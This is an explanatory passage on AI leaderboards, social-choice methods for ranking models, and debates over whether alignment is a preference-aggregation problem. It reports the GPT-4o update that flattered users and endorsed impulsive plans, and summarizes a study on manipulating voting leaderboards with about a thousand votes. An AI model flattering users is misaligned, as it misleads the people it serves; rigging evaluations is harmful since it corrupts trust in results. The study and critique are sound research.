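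This practice can raise a score in two ways. One is luck, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing many versions raised the top score by 50 to 100 points. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the effect came from an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports LMArena. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. That is far less than 100 points, but more than the 7-point gap between the top two models in November 2026.

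Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. The test shows that small differences in rank mean little, but it doesn't show that the site treated the copies differently.

A company can also gain by finding the version that appeals most to Arena's voters, and new votes don't correct for this as they do for luck. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is a benefit, which is true if Arena's voters want what other users want. Llama 4's rankings give some reason to doubt that they do. In April 2025, a version that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place, while the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

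Companies also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Weighting by $1/P$ corrects the ratings for this uneven sampling, but the favored companies still see more of the prompts. To test how useful such data is, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data.

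| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-style prompts | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena pointed out that an AI judge decided these wins on a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a model would gain on the leaderboard. It does show that a model can learn what suits Arena-style prompts without gaining general knowledge.

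The paper and LMArena roughly agree on how much data open models received. LMArena said the paper put their share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.5%.

Retiring models can distort the ranking too, because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired model's results still reflect the old mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that retiring one of four models halfway through could reorder the others. Weighting the votes can't fix this, because a retired model gets no new ones.

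Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, but Arena didn't adopt this. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several private versions and withdraw them. If Arena tested a model before release, it labels the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers, including some of the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

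### Who votes, and why

Arena's voters choose to take part, and nobody has drawn a representative sample to compare them with. Singh and colleagues describe the voters as skewed toward software developers, and cite a count of 33,000 released conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. More votes make the ratings more precise for this group, but no more representative of the public.

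Voters' intentions are also unknown. A visitor may want the better answer, enjoy the game or hope to promote a particular company. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection against such promotion. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues identified which model wrote a response with more than 95% accuracy, and estimated from simulations that roughly a thousand votes could shift a model's rank. The study does not show that anyone has carried out such an attack. The researchers worked with the leaderboard's developers on defenses.

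The votes also don't show whether another ranking rule would serve users better. Researchers can recount them under a different rule, because Arena has released part of its data and, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes, its ranking code. But companies built and selected their models with the existing rule in mind, and might have entered different models under another. Researchers would also need an independent measure of which ranking helped people more, and Arena doesn't collect one.

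### Two populations with the same results

Some questions can't be answered from pairwise results, however they are counted. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations choosing among six models, A to F. In the first, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the second, 50% rank A first, 30% rank B first and 20% rank C first, and everyone ranks F fourth. In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model wins every pairwise vote by 60% to 40%, so Arena's method returns the same order, A to F.

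Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. Everyone in the second population finds their favorite, but 40% of users in the first find only the three models they like least. Moving F into the top three would help those users, but in the second population it would replace somebody's favorite with a model that nobody ranks in their top three.

Haghtalab and colleagues measure this failure with local stability, a condition from research on electing committees. The top $k$ models, $W_k$, are locally stable if, for every model $a$ outside them,

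$$\Pr_i\big[\,i \text{ prefers } a \text{ to every model in } W_k\,\big] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{k}.$$

In the first population, 40% of users prefer F to all of A, B and C, which exceeds the limit of one third. A stable ranking must meet the condition for every $k$.

Their algorithm asks each user for several comparisons, so that it can tell which preferences belong together:

1. Find a lottery over small sets of models that is close to stable on average for the users who remain.
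2. From the sets in that lottery, pick the one that satisfies the most users. A user counts as satisfied if the set's best model, in their view, at least matches the best model of a randomly drawn set about a quarter of the time.
3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat, filling half of the remaining places each time.

Each round leaves at most about a quarter of its users unsatisfied, so the number of unsatisfied users shrinks faster than the number of places. To produce a ranking, the method builds sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and lists them in that order.

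The guarantee is weak. For a single set, it raises the limit from $1/k$ to slightly more than $16/k$, which rules out nothing until $k$ exceeds 16. For the ranking, the limit is about $64/k$. The case for the method therefore depends on its performance in tests.

For the main test, Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-rated models in a release of about 140,000 Arena votes. They simulated 20 groups of users, one for each of the largest prompt categories, and gave each group that category's ranking with random variation. With little variation, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated stability for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation, it violated stability only for the top five, and with high variation it never did. The new method was stable in every case, as was a simpler version that adds one model at a time but lacks the new method's guarantee.

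The two largest groups, with 30% of the simulated users, both put an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro first. Bradley–Terry ranked it sixth, so the top four and top five left it out, which seems to be why the failure occurred. The omission seems to have done little harm, because one group's second choice was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the overall ranking, and the other's was the overall runner-up. Local stability counts the people who would prefer a missing model without measuring how much better off they would be with it.

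The simulation also treats each category of prompt as a type of person, although the same person may ask about both code and poetry. Separate leaderboards for each kind of task would address that difference more directly. In one run with 39,080 users, the method needed a median of 24 comparisons per user, far more than most visitors would make.

### Benchmarks as voters

Researchers also rank models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Lanctot and colleagues treat each test as a voter that ranks the models by their scores on it. Developers then don't have to decide how many points on a mathematics test equal one point on a translation test.

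The choice of rule still affects the ranking. In an example with five tests from Lanctot and colleagues, model C beats both its rivals, but a Borda count or Elo rating ties it with A. Of the nine voting rules they compared, only maximal lotteries had all three of the properties noted earlier, which are choosing a Condorcet winner, ignoring copies and staying consistent when groups of voters merge. To get a full ranking, their method puts every model with a positive probability in the top tier, removes those models and repeats. A tier with several models can indicate a cycle.

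In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), Lanctot and other colleagues kept numerical ratings but replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with

$$\sum_{x \succ y} \sigma\Big(\frac{\theta_y-\theta_x}{\tau}\Big),$$

summed over all comparisons in which $x$ beat $y$. When $\tau$ is small, each comparison that the ratings get wrong adds about 1 and each one they get right adds about 0, so the method approximates the Kemeny rule. On 865 sets of real rankings, its results were on average very close to the exact Kemeny ranking. It gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating, but the Kemeny rule isn't immune to near-copies.

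Changing the rule doesn't remove the instability that comes from disagreement. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied 18 benchmarks, each made up of several tests. The more a benchmark's tests disagreed about the models, the more its overall ranking changed after irrelevant alterations, such as adding a weak model. In the 60/40 profile, adding the refusal likewise changes the Borda winner. If all the tests agreed, adding a weak model would change nothing. A benchmark of similar tests is therefore stable partly because it measures fewer things.

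When each test counts as a voter, whoever selects the tests also selects the voters. Ten similar coding tests, for example, cast ten votes based on coding ability. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because it lets evaluators set the importance of each skill, but the evaluators then have to justify the weights.

### Thumbs-up votes and the GPT-4o update

Leaderboard votes influence training mostly through developers' choices. In one well-documented case, user votes entered a deployed model's training directly. OpenAI used them to train an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

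In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI released it.

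The case shows that choosing how much weight to give each reward signal is a decision about aggregation, and that a signal that is useful alone can do harm when combined with others. It is weak evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test that removed only the ratings. The ratings also came only from users who chose to click, and each one judged a single response instead of comparing two.

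OpenAI's error in this case was to treat a moment's approval as a measure of what serves the user, and it repeated the error by relying on similar evidence in the trial before release. The case doesn't show that OpenAI combined conflicting preferences badly. If most people enjoy praise when they receive it, a Borda count, a maximal lottery and a rule that protects the worst-off group could all favor the flattering response. OpenAI said it would in future block a release over concerns about behavior even when user trials looked good, which gives expert judgment a veto over users' votes.

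## Arguments over whether alignment is a social choice problem

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, is a matter of combining people's preferences. For example, a different voting rule might not have prevented GPT-4o from flattering users.

### The case for choosing a rule openly

Mahendra Prasad connected social choice theory to AI alignment in a 2018 book chapter, *Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem*. Conitzer and colleagues argue at length that a developer who trains on conflicting judgments is already aggregating them, in a way that is hard to inspect and possibly flawed, so it is better to choose the aggregation rule deliberately. They expect this to produce fairer systems that more people accept. They also expect better answers to factual questions, since a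 varied group is less likely to miss something important.

| Question | Some of the options they discuss |
|---|---|
| Who votes? | A representative sample of the people the model affects, elected representatives, or delegates whom people choose for themselves |
| On what? | Single responses, probability distributions over responses, or written principles |
| In what format? | Comparisons, rankings, ratings or free text |
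| By which rule? | One that produces a ranking, a single winner, a set of winners or a lottery |

To make the rule visible, they propose an extra step before reward training. A jury ranks the responses to each prompt, the developer applies a stated voting rule to those rankings, and the reward model trains on the collective ranking. In the 60/40 example, the developer would have to decide at this step whether the full answer or the answer with warnings ranks first. The training data would then contain no disagreement about that prompt, so if the reward model could score each response freely, it would reproduce the order set by the developer's rule.

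A second version trains a model to predict how people with given characteristics would rate a response, then combines the predicted ratings of a simulated representative population. This could correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators if the predictions are accurate for people who supplied few labels. Conitzer and colleagues didn't test either version.

### Decisions that come before any vote

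*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that developers can't avoid ethical choices by deferring to society, because society has no single aggregate view for them to find. They must first decide who has standing, meaning whose views count, then how to measure those views and how to combine them. A vote can't settle standing by itself, because somebody has to decide who votes. Baum notes that women in the United States gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

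Suppose a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They benefit from the shorter trip, but the pollution also affects everyone else. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13% depending on their programming. Giving standing to everyone alive would still leave out future generations, who can't report their views, so someone would have to represent them.

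How preferences are measured can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The annual discount rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future doesn't matter at all. Some of the variation came from asking about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the methods. A developer could therefore get a cautious or a reckless model depending on how it asked the question.

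Baum concludes that these problems weaken the case for social choice and strengthen the case for building in a chosen ethical view. The first conclusion is a convincing reply to developers who hope to avoid ethics altogether. The second is weaker, because a developer who builds in a chosen view has also decided who has standing, namely whoever chose the view. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that if a society's values steer powerful AI systems, people have a reason to manipulate those values, or even to change who belongs to the society.

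### Combining what people would want on reflection

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had developed further together. Baum points out that this is a form of social choice, although writers on the proposal had barely discussed it as one.

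Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider the views of all humankind, with the programmers having no more say than anyone else. The AI would predict the views people would reach on reflection, then take account of their strength and clarity when combining them. A strong preference held by 10% of people might therefore counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the AI simply added up strengths, people in the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much as those in the larger group to outweigh them. The proposal therefore needs a way to compare strength of feeling between people, as average utility does.

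Supporters hope that reflection would remove contradictions within each person's views. Baum replies that it can also make those views worse. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful argument that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. One philosopher is weak evidence about everyone else, and Baum leaves open how often this happens. The result may also depend on whether people reflect alone or in groups, and for how long. A developer would have to settle these details in advance, and nobody could check the AI's prediction against an actual vote.

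### Where training differs from an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how preference training differs from a standard election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks them all. In training, the possible responses are unlimited and each annotator sees only a few. The annotators may not represent the public, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged.

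Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model must also generalize to new prompts. Doing so can involve a value judgment. Suppose annotators have voted on questions about rock climbing and illegal street racing, and a user asks about climbing skyscrapers without permission. The model may treat this as more like climbing or more like racing, depending on the features it has learned, and no annotator has voted on which comparison is right.

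Criteria from voting theory therefore need translating, and a translation can change their meaning. Dai and Fleisig propose a version of the Condorcet criterion under which response $a$ must score higher than $b$ by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\theta_i\cdot(a-b)\big] > \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta_i$ is person $i$'s list of feature weights. They say that the average captures the idea of majority preference, but it measures average utility. In the Pell Grant example, showing the information raises average utility by 1.2 even though 80% of students prefer not to see it. For any margin below 1.2, the translated criterion favors showing it, while the original criterion favors leaving it out.

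Even when the scores meet a criterion, the trained policy may not, because it also depends on the reference model. These differences limit which theorems apply, but when two groups want different answers to a new prompt, the model's response will still suit one group better or compromise between them. Dai and Fleisig treat aggregation as half of the problem, and say that RLHF researchers have focused almost entirely on the other half, generalization. They also argue that impossibility theorems don't make public input hopeless, because which criteria matter depends on the decision.

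### Whether preferences are the right input

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are evidence of what people value but shouldn't be the target of alignment. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and those preferences vary with context. An annotator who picks the less harmful response is applying a standard rather than saying which response they would like to receive.

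Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The result may measure users' enjoyment well, but it leaves out the writers' claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people with a stake in each system negotiate norms suited to its role, and align the system with those norms. A good assistant, for instance, would leave hard personal choices to its user and might refuse to harm others. They expect people to agree on such norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

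Defenders of social choice can reply that the theory isn't limited to preferences. Conitzer and colleagues note that it also covers grades, approvals and judgments about whether statements are true. People who negotiate norms also need a way to decide when they can't all agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, a voting rule that gives some people more power than others. They also suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on, but somebody then has to work out what those are. People in public consultations have often supported the same general principle, but their support doesn't show that they agree on how to apply it.

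The objection is stronger against current methods of collecting labels. If annotators say what they would enjoy, but the developer needs to know what the model should be allowed to do, adding annotators or improving the voting rule will not fix the mismatch.

Votes can also hide moral uncertainty. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish combining different people's views from weighing conflicting moral considerations. They observe that alignment methods tend to combine people's views to deal with moral uncertainty as well as disagreement. Suppose 60% of people are certain that the full answer is right and the rest are certain that it's wrong. A vote would split 60/40. If instead everyone were 60% sure that the full answer was right, the vote would be unanimous, and the developer would see no sign of doubt.

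### Fair principles

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task in alignment is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles. Gabriel warns that building a single moral doctrine into powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it and could lead to domination.

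In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling criticize two common goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both provide too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and give too little weight to the need to justify the system's behavior to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes.

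Developers still have to choose a process. In a 2020 article, Gabriel considers social choice as one option. Another is to look for values that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. A third is the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be.

People can disagree about what they would choose behind the veil. In the earlier example, response X has the higher average utility, while response Y leaves nobody badly off. Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should maximize average utility, which favors X. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the veil famous, argued for protecting the worst-off, which favors Y. So people looking for fair principles may still have to choose between welfare formulas.

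Fairness may also require measuring how much people have at stake. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A patient who needs to know a safe dose has a stronger claim to a full answer than a curious reader, but a developer who wants to respect both in proportion must decide how much stronger the patient's claim is.

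Gabriel and Keeling's demand for justification is still a useful test, because a policy can maximize average utility without giving the people who lose out any reason to accept the result.

### Deliberation and accountability

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished justifying a norm through solitary reasoning from justifying it to the people it affects, who can object. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. Ordinary labeling gives annotators no chance to hear one another's reasons and users no way to contest the outcome. A better formula for combining the labels would not change either of these facts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* adds that even a representative panel probably has authority over a model only if the developer consents.

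Some researchers propose that AI systems anticipate the objections of the people they affect. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a similar approach, centered on impartial deliberation, to identify principles for alignment. But *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* reports that language models' simulations still don't meet standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. Habermas also wanted real discussion with the people affected, which a simulation can supplement but not replace.

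People often still disagree after deliberating, so they still need to vote, but deliberation may make the vote easier to interpret. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues reported that discussion in deliberative polls tended to bring participants' rankings closer to a pattern in which the options lie along a single line and majority preferences can't cycle. The effect was clearer on issues that had received less public attention.

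Critics are right that no voting rule makes a company answerable to the public. An openly stated rule would at least let outsiders check whether the company had followed it, which they can't do when the rule is an unexamined result of training.

### Separate assistants for separate people

Conitzer and colleagues compare alignment to a group choosing a restaurant. If tastes differ sharply, the group can split up instead of making a minority eat somewhere it dislikes. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little loss in people using separate AI systems that barely affect anyone else. For example, one user could have a system that gives blunt answers and another could have one that gives gentle answers, without the two needing to vote.

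Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that a developer can personalize from judgments that must apply to all users. The two can be hard to tell apart. An answer about a risky hobby can affect rescuers as well as the person who asked, since an accident could endanger them too. Passengers in a self-driving car can choose their own music, but their choice of speed affects other people on the road. People must decide collectively how much harm to others justifies limiting a user's choice, even if each user decides everything within that limit.

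Separate systems can also come into conflict. Conitzer and colleagues warn that AIs with different goals may have to deal with one another, and that some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everyone. Personalization leaves fewer questions that need a collective answer, but they include some of the most serious.

### Models that don't follow their objective

Choosing an objective fairly achieves little if the trained model doesn't follow it. Suppose a developer picks response X, which has an average utility of 0.64, over response Y, which has 0.60. If the trained model gives X only 90% of the time and otherwise gives a useless answer worth 0, the average utility falls to 0.58, which is lower than if the model had reliably given Y.

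A voting rule that developers build into training can fail in the same way. An and Du warn that properties such as proportionality and resistance to misreporting are fragile when a system learns them from data, and that violations can go unnoticed. A developer could therefore announce a fair rule but release a model that doesn't apply it.

This is a good reason to work on reliability, but the choice of objective still matters. It would matter more if a model followed its objective perfectly, because the model would carry out an unfair objective as reliably as a fair one. Gabriel also argues that the technical and ethical sides of alignment affect each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for instance, expect a system to learn a limited set of norms more easily than many individual preferences. If they are right, a developer may have to weigh how well an objective reflects people's views against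 how reliably a model can learn it.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Evidence could narrow each of these disputes, but all of them also involve values.

| Dispute | What evidence could show | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Who has standing | How much the result changes when other groups take part | Who is entitled to a say |
| Preferences or norms | Whether people agree more about norms than about particular responses | Whether a model should do what people want or what they think is right |
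| Idealized preferences | Whether people's views converge as they learn and discuss more | Whether those views should override present ones |
| Fair principles | Which principles people accept after hearing the arguments | What makes a process fair |
| Deliberation | Whether simulated debates reach the same results as real ones | Whether people must take part in person for a decision to bind them |
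| Separate assistants | Whom a response affects besides the user, and how much | Which effects justify limiting the user's choice |
| Reliability | How often a model departs from its objective | How much risk of failure is acceptable in return for a fairer objective |

Some claims that look factual depend on a prior value judgment. One argument for social choice is that crowds make better decisions than individuals, but Baum points out that nobody can test this without first saying what "better" means. Patients' health provides a standard for judging a drug dose, but when the question is whether a model should explain a risky hobby, using the crowd's own opinion as the standard would make the argument circular.
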